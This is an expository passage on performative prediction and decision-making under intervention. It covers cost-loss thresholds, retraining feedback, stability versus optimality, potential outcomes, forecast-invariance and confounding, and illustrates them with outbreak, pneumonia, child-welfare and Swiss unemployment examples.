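An officer who restricts above some threshold does at least take precautions, and she can use the cost-loss rule to set the threshold. Suppose restrictions prevent three quarters of severe outbreaks, as they do when they lower the probability from 0.8 to 0.2. If the no-action forecast is *q*, doing nothing has an expected loss of 100*q*, and restricting has an expected loss of 25*q* + 20. Restricting is better when 75*q* is more than 20, which means *q* is above about 0.27. This is the cost-loss rule with a cost of 20 and an avoidable loss of 75.

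The derivation works only because *q* is the no-action forecast. Anyone who applies the threshold to an announced number assumes, usually without noticing, that it is a forecast of what would happen if she did nothing. If officers have always restricted, the as-usual forecast is 0.2. An officer who compares it with the threshold of 0.27 will lift the restrictions, and her expected loss will rise from 40 to 80.

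The officer can also go wrong by following the unread forecast. Suppose a milder disease has a no-action forecast of 0.3, and restrictions would lower the probability to 0.075. If she would restrict half the time without a forecast, the unread forecast is about 0.19. That is below the threshold, so she does nothing, and her expected loss is 30 instead of the 27.5 it would have been with restrictions.

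The same error can arise when analysts update a forecast. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a parable about flu. In a population that has never had the vaccine, many people get vaccinated after seeing estimates of the risk. Later estimates come from the vaccinated population, so the risk looks low and vaccination seems unnecessary. The paper also imagines a score for emergency hospital admissions that correctly shows a certain drug to be dangerous. Doctors who see the score take their patients off the drug. If analysts then refit the score using the original prescriptions and the later admissions, they will underestimate the drug's danger.

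Using a threshold also means assuming that the people at highest risk gain most from the action. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes employment services that give scarce training places to job seekers with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment, assuming they benefit most. Suppose training lowers one person's risk from 0.9 to 0.85 and another's from 0.5 to 0.2. Even with perfect forecasts of risk without training, a job center following this rule would give its last place to the first person, who benefits less.

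### Refitting to last year's outcomes

Forecasters usually respond to errors by refitting to new data. Suppose the officer oversees many districts and restricts in all of them when the forecast is above 0.5. Each year, the team announces the previous year's rate of severe outbreaks. In the first year it announces 0.8, so she restricts everywhere and the rate falls to 0.2. The next year it announces 0.2, so she does nothing and the rate returns to 0.8. The forecasts alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 for as long as the team uses this method, and they are wrong by 0.6 every year. Her average loss per district is 60, whereas it would be 40 if she restricted every year. Data from more districts would not help, because the team already reports the previous year's rate exactly.

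Liley and colleagues studied this process for medical risk scores, assuming that a higher score always prompts a larger intervention. The refitted scores end up alternating between two values if the response function is steep at its only fixed point, and they converge if interventions respond gently enough to the score. They consider convergence undesirable too, because the final score predicts the risk that remains after people have acted on it. For the officer who restricts with probability *F*, the forecasts settle at 0.5, which is neither her risk if she does nothing nor her risk if she restricts.

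They also construct a case where analysts improve their fitting method every year and the score still performs worse in use. A hospital that judged the updates by their observed performance might reject a better model.

The problem comes from the quantity the analysts re-estimate. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) considers a forecast of what would happen if nobody deployed the system. In the setting it studies, analysts who keep estimating that quantity get about the same forecast after each refit, even though the deployed system is changing the outcomes.

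### Stable models and optimal models

In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt turned this feedback into a general theory of machine learning. A predictive model has parameters θ, which are the numbers that determine its predictions. Once people use the model, the cases that arise follow a distribution D(θ), which depends on those parameters. Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average penalty for error when model θ predicts the cases that model φ has produced. This notation gives exact conditions for performative stability and optimality:

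- θ is *performatively stable* if no other model θ′ has a lower Risk(θ′, D(θ));
- θ is *performatively optimal* if no other model θ′ has a lower Risk(θ′, D(θ′)).

A stable model is a fixed point of retraining. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that stability is easy to check by collecting current data, finding the model that fits them best, and seeing whether it fits them better than the one in use. Optimality is harder to check, because the data do not show which cases another model would have produced.

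The 2020 theorem uses three quantities to give a condition under which repeated retraining reaches a stable model. The first is the *sensitivity* ε. If two models differ by a distance *d*, the distributions of cases they produce differ by at most ε*d*. The *smoothness* β limits how much a shift in the cases can change the slope of the penalty. The *strong convexity* γ is the least curvature the penalty can have, and the more sharply the penalty curves, the less a given change in slope moves the best-fitting model. So if two models differ by *d*, the slopes for their cases differ by at most βε*d*, and the models that best fit those cases differ by at most βε*d*/γ.

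If ε is less than γ/β, each round of retraining therefore brings any two models closer together, and retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. If any one of the three assumptions fails, convergence is not guaranteed.

For a single announced probability and a squared-error penalty, β and γ are both 2, and ε is the largest absolute slope of the response function. The condition then requires the response function to be flatter than the diagonal everywhere, as it is for the officer who restricts with probability *F*. The threshold officer's response function jumps, so it has no finite ε.

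Retraining can converge on a stable model that predicts poorly. For example, suppose a bank's depositors respond evenly to the forecast probability of failure, *F*, so that the bank fails with probability 0.1 + 0.8*F*. The only stable forecast is 0.5, and retraining leads there from any starting point because the slope, 0.8, is less than 1. The bank then fails half the time, and the average squared error is 0.25. If the forecast were 0, the bank would fail one time in ten, and the error would be only 0.10. At a distance *d* from 0.5, the error is 0.25 − 0.6*d*², so the stable forecast is the least accurate one possible.

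Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the only stable model can be the worst one, by an arbitrarily large margin, even when retraining converges to it. In the bank example, if the response has slope *s* and its fixed point is 0.5, a forecast at distance *d* from 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25 + (1 − 2*s*)*d*², so 0.5 is the best forecast when *s* is below one half and the worst when *s* is above it.

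Their general result has the same threshold, ε = γ/(2β), which is half the limit for retraining. Up to that level, the performative risk (each model's error on the cases it produces itself) is guaranteed to be convex, or bowl-shaped, so a learner can find the optimum by trying small changes and keeping those that help. The guarantee also requires that any fixed model's error be no higher on the cases produced by a blend of two models than on a mixture of the cases the two produce separately.

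Above the threshold the guarantee no longer holds, but the stable model may still be the best. The officer who restricts with probability *F* has a sensitivity of 0.6, yet the average squared error of her forecasts is 0.25 + 2.2*d*², where *d* is the forecast's distance from 0.5, so the error is lowest at the fixed point, 0.5. Sensitivity measures the strength of a response but not its direction, and when the response is self-defeating, the error grows as the forecast moves away from the fixed point.

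Miller and colleagues therefore advise forecasters to learn how the cases respond and then calculate the best model, instead of retraining until nothing changes. At the bank, a forecaster could announce 0.2 for a long period and 0.6 for another. She would see failure rates of 0.26 and 0.58, and if she knew the response was a straight line, she could work out the whole line from these two points. Much of the research has nonetheless aimed for stability as a substitute for optimality. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that stable models are easier to find and certify, that the main methods need only retraining, and that stable and optimal models coincide under certain conditions.

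### When people respond strongly

Later work has tried to do without the limit on sensitivity, partly by measuring the response differently. The 2020 theorem compares models by their parameters, but people react to predictions, and two neural networks with different parameters can make the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore lets the cases depend on the model's predictions rather than its parameters.

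For models compared by their parameters, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that just beyond the limit, finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. This result concerns models with many parameters. When the forecast is a single announced probability and the response to it is continuous, a forecaster can find a fixed point by repeatedly halving an interval that contains one.

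*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the difficulty by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. Suppose the officer's team announces the average rate over all past years instead of last year's rate. Starting from 0.8, with the officer's threshold at 0.5, its forecasts are 0.8, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.56, 0.5 and so on, approaching 0.5. No single forecast is stable here, but a random choice among the forecasts made so far is nearly stable, because hardly any fixed forecast would have had a lower average error over the outcomes those forecasts produced.

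Farina and Perdomo prove that this works for any response, including one with jumps. The learning method's average error per round must exceed that of the best single model in hindsight by at most an amount that shrinks to zero over time. Unlike Perdomo's earlier method, theirs also works when forecasts change the features of the cases.

But the method does not help the officer, because she still restricts only every other year, with an average loss of 60. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) is closer to her problem because it judges a decision rule by the decision-maker's loss on the outcomes the rule causes. It looks for a single model of outcome probabilities, an "omnipredictor", from which people with many different losses could each derive their best rule.

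*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can converge however strong the feedback is, if the feedback is positive and part of the outcome does not depend on the model. Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the videos with high predictions. Suppose viewers watch one video for 2 + 1.5*f* minutes, where *f* is the predicted time and the 2 reflects the video's quality. If the platform starts with a prediction of 10 and retrains, its predictions rise to 17, then 27.5, and grow without limit. Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions (regularization). With a penalty that halves each new prediction, they fall from 10 to 8.5 to 7.375 and settle at 4. A video with a quality of 1 settles at 2, so the predictions end up proportional to quality.

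These predictions rank the videos correctly but do not come true, because viewers watch the better video for 8 minutes when the prediction is 4. This may not matter to a platform that only needs a ranking. But the ranking can also be wrong if promotion works better for some videos than for others. A video of quality 2 whose viewers respond with a strength of 0.5 would settle at about 1.3, below the worse video's 2.

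With Hardt's analysis, the team can also separate the feedback from the rest of the outcome after only two rounds of retraining. For the officer who restricts with probability *F*, forecasts that start at 0.6 go to 0.44 and then 0.536, changes of −0.16 and 0.096. Dividing the second change by the first gives −0.6, the strength of her response. Subtracting the effect of the first forecast from the second forecast gives 0.44 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.8, the probability of a severe outbreak after a forecast of 0, when she never restricts. The team has therefore recovered the no-action forecast from years in which she often restricted.

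The calculation works only if the officer's response is linear and stays the same from year to year. If the disease or her trust in the team changes between refits, the ratio no longer measures her response alone. For the threshold officer, whose forecasts alternate between 0.8 and 0.2, the same arithmetic gives a no-action forecast of 1, but the true figure is 0.8.

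## Comparing action with doing nothing

The officer cannot decide whether to restrict from the no-action forecast of 0.8 alone, because the decision also depends on how much restrictions would lower the probability of a severe outbreak. If they lower it to 0.2, she is 40 better off. If they lower it only to 0.75, they reduce the expected loss by 5 but cost 20, so she is 15 worse off.

She therefore needs a forecast for each option. Write *p*₀ for the probability if she does nothing, *p*ₐ for the probability under act *a*, *L* for the loss from a severe outbreak and *c*ₐ for the cost of the act. The net gain from the act is

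*L*(*p*₀ − *p*ₐ) − *c*ₐ.

She should choose the act with the largest net gain, or do nothing if no net gain is positive. If restricting is the only alternative to doing nothing, she should restrict when doing so lowers the probability by more than *c*/*L*, which is 0.2 here. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) contrasts this kind of rule, which sets a threshold on the effect of acting, with "targeting on baseline risk", which sets the threshold on *p*₀ alone.

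Suppose she could also order people to wear masks, which would cause a loss of 5 and lower the probability to 0.5. The net gain would be 25, compared with 40 for restrictions, so restrictions would still be better. She would reach the same choice by comparing total expected losses, which are 80 for doing nothing, 55 for masks and 40 for restrictions. Subtracting each from 80 doesn't change how the acts rank, but it shows how much each improves on doing nothing.

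### Two outcomes for every case

Statisticians usually describe such comparisons in terms of *potential outcomes*, a framework that Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Formalising causal inference as prediction on a target population*, attribute to Neyman and Rubin. Every outbreak has two potential outcomes: *Y*₀ is what happens if the officer does nothing, and *Y*₁ is what happens if she restricts. Each is 1 if the outbreak is severe and 0 if it isn't. Let *D* be 1 if she restricts and 0 if she does nothing. The outcome that people actually see is then

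*Y* = *Y*₁*D* + *Y*₀(1 − *D*).

Nobody sees both potential outcomes of the same outbreak. The no-action forecast is the probability that *Y*₀ is 1, while an ordinary forecast is the probability that *Y* is 1, which mixes the two potential outcomes. If the officer restricts with probability *d*, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the outbreak is, the ordinary forecast is 0.2*d* + 0.8(1 − *d*). This equals the as-usual forecast of 0.2 if the officer always restricts, and the unread forecast of 0.5 if the officer restricts half the time without a forecast.

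She cannot recover the two probabilities from the mixture. She would get a forecast of 0.5 if restrictions lowered the probability from 0.8 to 0.2 and she restricted half the time, but also if the probability were 0.5 whatever she did. Restrictions have a net gain of 40 in the first case and a net loss of 20 in the second.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) discuss a case from child welfare. Workers who take calls about possible neglect or abuse decide which to "screen in" for investigation and which to "screen out". They want to know how likely it is that someone will report the child again if they screen the call out. But the records include children who did better because an investigation brought services to their families. A model that learns from all the records can therefore predict a low risk for the children services help most, and workers who rely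 on it may screen those children out.

This error is easy to make, even for a programmer who knows about the problem. Zhang and Coston asked eleven language models to write prediction code for child welfare, health care and employment. When the prompt gave no hint, none of the six older models wrote code that predicted the no-action outcome in child welfare or health care. The five newer ones did so in 23 percent of child-welfare responses and 2 percent of health-care responses. In 57 percent of their child-welfare responses, the newer models included a statement that past decisions had affected the outcomes but wrote code that did not correct for this. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99 to 100 percent of responses were correct.

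### High risk and high benefit

Organizations often help the people who would do worst without help, partly because that risk is easier to estimate than the effect of helping. This works well if the people at highest risk also benefit most. In Swiss employment records, Zezulka and Genin found that training tended to help workers at high risk of long-term unemployment the most, but those workers had been less likely than others to get into the most effective programs.

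Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, found a different pattern in an experiment from 2017 and 2018. The City University of New York and the organization ideas42 randomly chose which students would receive extra texts and emails about renewing their financial aid applications, from more than 53,000 community-college students who had not yet renewed. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37 to 43 percent in the first year and from 38 to 50 percent in the second.

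Athey and colleagues estimate that a college able to remind only some students to apply would do best to start with those moderately likely to apply on their own. In one of the two years, reminding half the students in this way would have achieved about 75 percent of the benefit of reminding everyone. They estimate that starting with the students least likely to apply would work very poorly, and worse than starting with those most likely to apply.

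A small push helps most when a person is about as likely to act as not. Suppose a reminder multiplies a student's odds of applying by 1.5. It raises a 50 percent chance to 60 percent, but a 5 percent chance only to about 7 percent, and a 95 percent chance to about 97 percent. Athey and colleagues used a simple model that assumes reminders change everyone's odds by the same factor. Choosing students with this model worked substantially better than using a more flexible method that estimated each student's benefit directly, because the direct estimates were noisy. A no-action forecast can therefore help predict who will benefit, if someone has measured how the benefit varies with the forecast.

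The right order of priority also depends on the field. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) examined five datasets and found that the relationship between risk and benefit varied among them. For a policymaker who wants the largest total benefit, choosing people by estimated benefit did at least as well as choosing them by risk in all five, even when the estimates were badly biased. The advantage shrinks if she gives extra weight to people at high risk. She may have good moral reasons for that, but those people will not necessarily benefit most.

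### What "high risk" can mean

Zezulka and Genin think the trouble with forecasts that guide decisions comes largely from the ambiguity of sentences like "This patient is high risk." Such a sentence can mean that the patient is at high risk:

- *whatever you do*, as when restrictions lower the risk of a severe outbreak only from 0.8 to 0.75;
- *unless you intervene*, as when they lower it from 0.8 to 0.2;
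- *if you proceed as usual*, which leaves open what would happen if you did something else.

"Low risk" is ambiguous in the same way. It can even mean "low risk unless you intervene", if the treatment would do harm.

Ordinary statistical forecasts have the "as usual" meaning. That suits gamblers and insurers, who don't decide how to treat the patient. A doctor who does decide could fairly ask what "as usual" means, and why the forecaster is guessing what she will do instead of helping her choose. People tend to read such a forecast as having one of the other two meanings. The doctors in the pneumonia example would send asthmatic patients home if they took "low risk" to mean low risk whatever they did. A caseworker who takes a job seeker's high risk score to mean he will stay unemployed whatever happens may give the training place to someone else, while a colleague who takes it to mean "unless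 you intervene" will offer him the place at once.

Reporting only the no-action risk still leaves some ambiguity. If a forecaster says that a patient is at high risk unless the hospital admits her, listeners will assume that admission would help unless told otherwise. Zezulka and Genin therefore want forecasters to report both potential outcomes. They also suggest that doctors in the pneumonia case could simply admit everyone whose no-action risk is above a threshold. But that works only if hospital treatment helps high-risk patients enough, and the New York results show that nobody should assume it does.

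They prefer this to announcing a forecast that comes true after people react to it, which can leave patients worse off, as in the pneumonia example. A forecast that comes true can also hide the harm it does. If caseworkers deny training to people with a high predicted risk, those people will stay unemployed, and the forecast will seem to have been right. Philosophers of science often advise forecasters to consider how much harm their errors could do. Zezulka and Genin reply that this advice cannot help when an accurate forecast causes the harm.

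Reporting both outcomes also has an advantage over methods that report only which people to help. Suppose one caseworker, Harry, wants to train the hundred people who would gain most, and another, Doris, wants to train the hundred who would do worst without training. Wallace, a job seeker, is on Doris's list but not on Harry's. The lists do not show whether training would help Wallace nearly as much as the last person on Harry's list, or hardly at all. If Harry and Doris knew Wallace's prospects with and without training, they could see how much they disagreed about him. In the Swiss data, estimates of both outcomes showed that people on both sides of the argument could accept giving priority to high-risk workers, because it would reduce the gap between men's and women's chances of finding work without raising long-term unemployment.

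### Why option-by-option forecasts can be correct

No single forecast could be correct in the Covid example from Boeken and colleagues. But the forecast changed only how likely policy-makers were to impose distancing (*D*). It did not change the potential outcomes, which are what would happen without distancing (*Y*₀) and with it (*Y*₁).

Boeken and colleagues call this property *forecast-invariance*. Let *F* be the forecast, *A* the act and *Y* the outcome. The outcome given the act is forecast-invariant if, for every forecast,

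P(*Y* | *A*, do(*F*)) = P(*Y* | *A*),

where do(*F*) means that someone sets the forecast to *F*. Once you know the act, the forecast makes no further difference. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change makes forecasts in this conditional form when it projects global temperatures under several scenarios for air pollution.

Their Theorem 1 states when the causal structure alone guarantees a correct option-by-option forecast. Suppose you know which variables influence which, but not how strong the influences are or what form they take. The theorem shows that these three conditions are equivalent:

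1. A correct forecast exists however the influences work.
2. The outcome given the act is forecast-invariant however they work.
3. The act blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome.

If the act blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome, the forecast does not affect the outcome once the act is known. P(*Y* | *A*) is then the same whatever the forecasters announce, so announcing that probability is correct.

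To prove the converse, Boeken and colleagues construct a case where every forecast is wrong. Suppose the forecast can also influence the outbreak through the public, and the public is contrary. If the forecasters give a probability of 0.6 for any of the officer's options, people behave so that the true probability is 0.3 whatever she does, and the forecast is wrong about that option. If the forecasters don't give 0.6 for any option, people behave so that the true probability is 0.6 whatever she does, and the forecast is wrong about every option. Real people are rarely so contrary, so a correct forecast may still exist when there is this second path, but the causal structure no longer guarantees one.

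A hidden common cause of the act and the outcome can also break forecast-invariance, even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the act. Suppose half of all outbreaks involve a dangerous strain, which the officer can recognize but the forecasters cannot. With restrictions, the probability of a severe outbreak is 0.3 for the dangerous strain and 0.1 for the ordinary one. After an alarming forecast she always restricts, so the probability of a severe outbreak given restrictions is 0.2. After a reassuring forecast she restricts only if she sees the dangerous strain, so the probability given restrictions is 0.3. The restrictions work equally well after either forecast, but after the reassuring one they are also evidence of the dangerous strain. Forecasters avoid this problem if they predict the probability of a severe outbreak under an intervention that imposes restrictions regardless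 of the strain, which is 0.2 after either forecast.

Even a correct option-by-option forecast may contain numbers that nobody ever checks. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about every act that might follow it. Suppose the team announces probabilities of 0.8 for doing nothing and 0.2 for restrictions, and the officer always restricts. If the true no-action probability is only 0.3, the forecast is still observationally correct. Her expected loss is 40, though it would be 30 if she did nothing, and she can't discover the mistake from outcomes because she always restricts. This also makes it hard to reward forecasters for honesty about the options that the officer rejects.

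### One model for different goals

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* extends option-by-option forecasts to many people, decisions and goals. Its main example is a school district that predicts which students will fail to graduate, so it can help them. The paper treats the decision as an input to the prediction, using a function *p*(*x*, *d*) that gives the probability that a student with features *x* graduates if the district makes decision *d*.

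The district can then calculate the expected loss of each decision and choose the one with the lowest. The function already contains a probability for every decision, so the district can compare them all before it makes one. This avoids circularity, even though the prediction and the best decision depend on each other. If the district later decides to weigh graduation against the cost of tutoring differently, it can use the same function with a new loss.

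The true function may be too complicated to learn, and a simple approximation can be useless. Suppose there are two kinds of student and two kinds of support. Students graduate with probability 0.8 if the support suits them and 0.2 if it doesn't. If the district assigns support at random, each kind of student graduates half the time, and so do the students who get each kind of support. A standard logistic regression, which adds a contribution from the student to one from the support, will predict 0.5 in every case, so the district can't use it to choose which support to offer.

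The paper therefore asks for something weaker than a fully accurate function. It starts with a list of possible losses and a list of rival decision rules. For each loss, the model must correctly estimate the average loss of every rival rule, and of the rule that looks best according to the model itself. That is enough to make the model's rule at least as good as its rivals, apart from small errors of estimation:

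- the real loss of the model's rule is close to the model's estimate of it;
- that estimate is no higher than the estimate for any rival, because the model's rule looks best by the model's own estimates;
- the estimate for each rival is close to the rival's real loss.

The paper proves that a model with these properties always exists, however complicated the world is. The model's complexity depends on the losses and rules in the lists and on the number of available decisions. The result assumes that decisions change outcomes but not people's features, so it would not apply to a bank whose applicants open new lines of credit to raise the scores it gives them.

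The same model can be used to pursue good or bad goals. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) demonstrates with simulated outcomes that changing only the decision rule turns a model built for accurate prediction into one that brings about a chosen outcome. The officer can use option-by-option forecasts to work out how to get the outcome she wants, but not to decide whether she should want it.

Forecasters may also be too uncertain to give one reliable probability for each act. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) gives a set of plausible outcomes for each act and recommends the act whose worst plausible outcome is best. Its method guarantees that the set for the chosen act is likely to contain the actual outcome. The rule is cautious, so one unlikely but plausible bad outcome can lead it to reject an act that is better on average.

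### When the forecast has other effects

Zezulka and Genin assume that reporting the potential outcomes doesn't change them, but they describe two ways it could. Doctors who hear that a patient will do well in hospital may become complacent and treat her less carefully. A patient who overhears the prediction may become so alarmed that treatment works less well. They think forecasters can usually avoid these effects if the people who make decisions don't also carry them out, and if forecasters keep the predictions private or communicate them carefully.

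Those conditions are realistic for a caseworker who assigns people to a course that someone else teaches. They are much less realistic for the health officer, because the people who must follow her restrictions may also hear the forecast. Suppose the team announces that restrictions will lower the probability to 0.2, and people feel so safe that they ignore many of the rules. If the true probability under restrictions is then 0.65, restricting has an expected loss of 85, which is worse than doing nothing.

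A no-action forecast can also change its own outcome. Suppose people stay at home on their own in response to an alarming forecast, so that a no-action forecast of *f* makes the true no-action probability 0.8 − 0.2*f*. The correct no-action forecast is then a fixed point, about 0.67. If restrictions still lower the probability to 0.2, their net gain is about 27 instead of 40. If people instead stay at home only when the forecast is above 0.6, and doing so lowers the no-action probability from 0.8 to 0.5, no forecast is correct, which is the same problem the team had with the threshold officer.

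The team can solve this problem by making the forecast depend on what the public does as well as what the officer does. The probability of a severe outbreak is 0.8 if she does nothing and people go out, 0.5 if she does nothing and they stay at home, and 0.2 if she restricts. These numbers are correct whatever the team announces. They are also enough to show that she should restrict, because her expected loss is 40 if she does and either 80 or 50 if she does nothing. But if the restrictions themselves cause a loss of 35, her expected loss from restricting is 55. She then needs to know how likely people are to stay at home, which depends on the forecast.

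Boeken and colleagues admit that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. They mention another approach, used for Covid in Germany and Poland, in which researchers forecast only a short time ahead, before new public-health measures could have much effect. Such forecasts are easier to get right, but they are little help to someone deciding whether to introduce the measures.

### What counts as doing nothing

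"Doing nothing" usually means giving some particular treatment. For Zhang and Coston, it means screening out a call in child welfare, or giving standard care in medicine. In the New York experiment, students who didn't get the extra reminders still got the usual emails from their college, so the gain of about 6 percentage points in 2017 came from adding the reminders to those emails. A college that sends no emails could not assume the same gain.

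If the officer has a correct forecast for every available option, she can use any of them as the baseline, because the differences between options stay the same. The baseline matters if she compares an act with something that would not actually happen if she didn't act. Zezulka and Genin criticize a proposal to predict how pneumonia patients would do under *ideal* treatment. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know how he would do as an outpatient, because he will be an outpatient if she doesn't admit him.

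Zhang and Coston state two assumptions that give the baseline a definite meaning. *Consistency* requires the recorded outcome to be the potential outcome under the decision actually made. This is doubtful if one office closes the file on a screened-out call while another asks the child's school to keep watch, because "screened out" then describes two different treatments. *No interference* requires the decision about one person not to affect anyone else's outcome. Outbreaks often violate this assumption, since restrictions in one district can protect the next. A no-action forecast for one district is then incomplete unless it specifies what neighboring districts will do.

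The comparison is also complicated by time, because an officer who does nothing this week can still restrict next week. Suppose she could wait and restrict only if cases rise. She would then restrict half the time, at an average cost of 10, and the probability of a severe outbreak would be 0.25, so her expected loss would be 35. Compared with never restricting, acting now has a net gain of 40, but waiting has a larger net gain of 45.

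If she asks only what will happen if she does nothing *this week*, the forecasters have to guess what she will do afterwards. The answer is 0.8 if she never restricts and 0.25 if she restricts when cases rise. An honest forecast would mix the two, and her later decisions might depend on later forecasts. To avoid this, the forecasters have to predict the results of complete plans, such as "never restrict" or "restrict next week if cases rise". A yes-or-no choice each week for ten weeks allows 1,024 sequences, without counting plans that respond to news. In practice, she can compare only a few plans, and the best one may not be among them.

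## Learning what would happen without action

An officer who acts on every warning stops learning what happens when she doesn't. Before she has forecasts, she sometimes restricts and sometimes does nothing, so she has records of outbreaks with and without restrictions. Once she restricts whenever the forecast is high, she gets no new records of dangerous outbreaks without restrictions. If the disease then becomes milder, she will go on restricting, and her records won't show that she could stop.

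People who withhold an action because of a forecast have the opposite problem, since they don't see what would have happened if they had acted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital with a limited supply of ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers it only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10 percent. If the model puts certain patients who have had stem-cell transplants below that threshold, they stop getting ECMO and their survival may worsen. If better machines later make the treatment worthwhile for these patients, nobody will notice, because they no longer receive it.

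Evidence of what would have happened otherwise can be lost even when the forecast doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which make the outcome match the prediction, from "operative" ones, which change only how the outcome comes about. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died even with it. His record looks the same as that of a patient who died after withdrawal but whom treatment would have saved.

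### Grave and mild outbreaks

Old records are the cheapest place to look for the missing outcomes. Suppose officers can tell at the start whether an outbreak is grave or mild, and half of all outbreaks are grave. They restrict in 90 percent of grave outbreaks and 10 percent of mild ones. A grave outbreak becomes severe with probability 0.9 if they do nothing and 0.5 if they restrict. For a mild outbreak the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. Restrictions therefore help in both kinds. On average, the records of 1,000 outbreaks look like this:

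| | Officers did nothing | Officers restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Grave | 45 severe out of 50 | 225 severe out of 450 |
| Mild | 135 severe out of 450 | 5 severe out of 50 |
| All | 180 out of 500 (0.36) | 230 out of 500 (0.46) |

Anyone who reads only the bottom row will think that restrictions make severe outbreaks more likely. This is *confounding*: gravity influences both the decision and the outcome, so the outbreaks that officers left alone were mostly mild. To correct for it, a statistician takes the risk at each level of gravity and weights it by how common that level is among all outbreaks:

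- doing nothing: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6
- restricting: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3

With the usual losses of 100 for a severe outbreak and 20 for restrictions, the expected loss is 60 for doing nothing and 50 for restricting. The raw figures would have given 36 and 66, which favors doing nothing. An officer who can see how grave the outbreak is doesn't need the bottom row, even if she follows EDT. She should restrict in grave outbreaks, where her expected loss is 70 instead of 90. In mild ones it is 30 either way. The raw figures were misleading because officers had sensibly restricted mostly in grave outbreaks.

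The correction works only if the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and a rough measure of how grave an outbreak was may not be enough. Suppose the officers knew how grave each outbreak really was, and acted on that, but the records contain only a test result that correctly identifies grave and mild outbreaks 80 percent of the time. Weighting by the test result gives 0.40 for doing nothing and 0.43 for restricting, so restrictions still look harmful.

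Weighting also works only if officers left some grave outbreaks unrestricted. If they had imposed restrictions in all of them, the table would have an empty cell that no weighting could fill. A strict threshold rule produces many such cells, but it still allows one useful comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity. Outbreaks with forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501 are nearly alike, but an officer with a threshold of 0.5 imposes restrictions only in the second. The difference in their outcomes shows the effect of restrictions near the threshold, but not far from it.

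Another suggestion, from *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, is that hospitals give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Analysts could also look for cases where doctors had no computer prediction, or where they treated a patient despite a bad one. The second group could be misleading, because doctors may have persisted with patients who looked stronger than their scores suggested, and those patients would have done better than the rest even without the treatment.

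### Asthma patients and the Swiss unemployed

The pneumonia model that gave asthmatic patients a low risk of death was trained on data with an empty cell. The model comes from a 1997 study in which Gregory Cooper and colleagues compared machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia deaths, and Rich Caruana and colleagues made the case widely known in 2015. According to Zezulka and Genin, the modelers noticed the low risk only after they had finished, and it surprised them because asthma and pneumonia both affect the lungs.

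Doctors and modelers both had asthma on file, so it was not a hidden cause here. The records included no asthmatics treated at home, because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. More records from the same hospitals would have had the same gap. Deleting asthma from the model would not have helped either, because the model would then have given these patients about the same risk as similar patients without asthma, when their risk at home was probably higher. Zezulka and Genin point out that nobody had behaved badly and the care was good, so records can mislead without a history of injustice.

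Records can be more useful when officials have made varied decisions about similar people. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, used Swiss files on about 100,000 people registered as unemployed in 2003. Caseworkers could assign each person to one of six kinds of program or to none. The researchers limited the data to the German-speaking cantons and made one other exclusion, which left 64,296 people. They used half to fit their models and the other half to simulate new policies. The outcome was long-term unemployment, defined as twelve consecutive months without work after the program started.

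The files gave the same "no program" code to people whom caseworkers had left without a program and to people who had found a job before a caseworker could assign them to one. Because everyone in the second group had found work, counting them would have made doing nothing look better than it was. Zezulka and Genin therefore estimated when each person without a program would have started one, and also dropped the 5,076 who had already found work by then.

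They estimate that the three most effective kinds of program (vocational training, computer courses and language courses) lowered the risk of long-term unemployment by 5 to 11 percentage points on average. Job-search and employment programs raised it by about 2 to 3 points. The effects varied widely from person to person.

From such estimates one can calculate the results of a new policy before anyone adopts it. The method is the weighting used for the outbreaks, with the new policy's decisions in place of the old ones. If officers restricted in every grave outbreak and no mild one, for example, the probability of a severe outbreak would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4. Zezulka and Genin prove that this works under five assumptions:

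- consistency holds (each recorded outcome belongs to the decision actually made);
- the records include every common cause of the decision and the outcome;
- the new policy makes no decision about a kind of person for whom it has no precedent;
- each program works as well for each kind of person as before;
- the policy does not change what kinds of people become unemployed.

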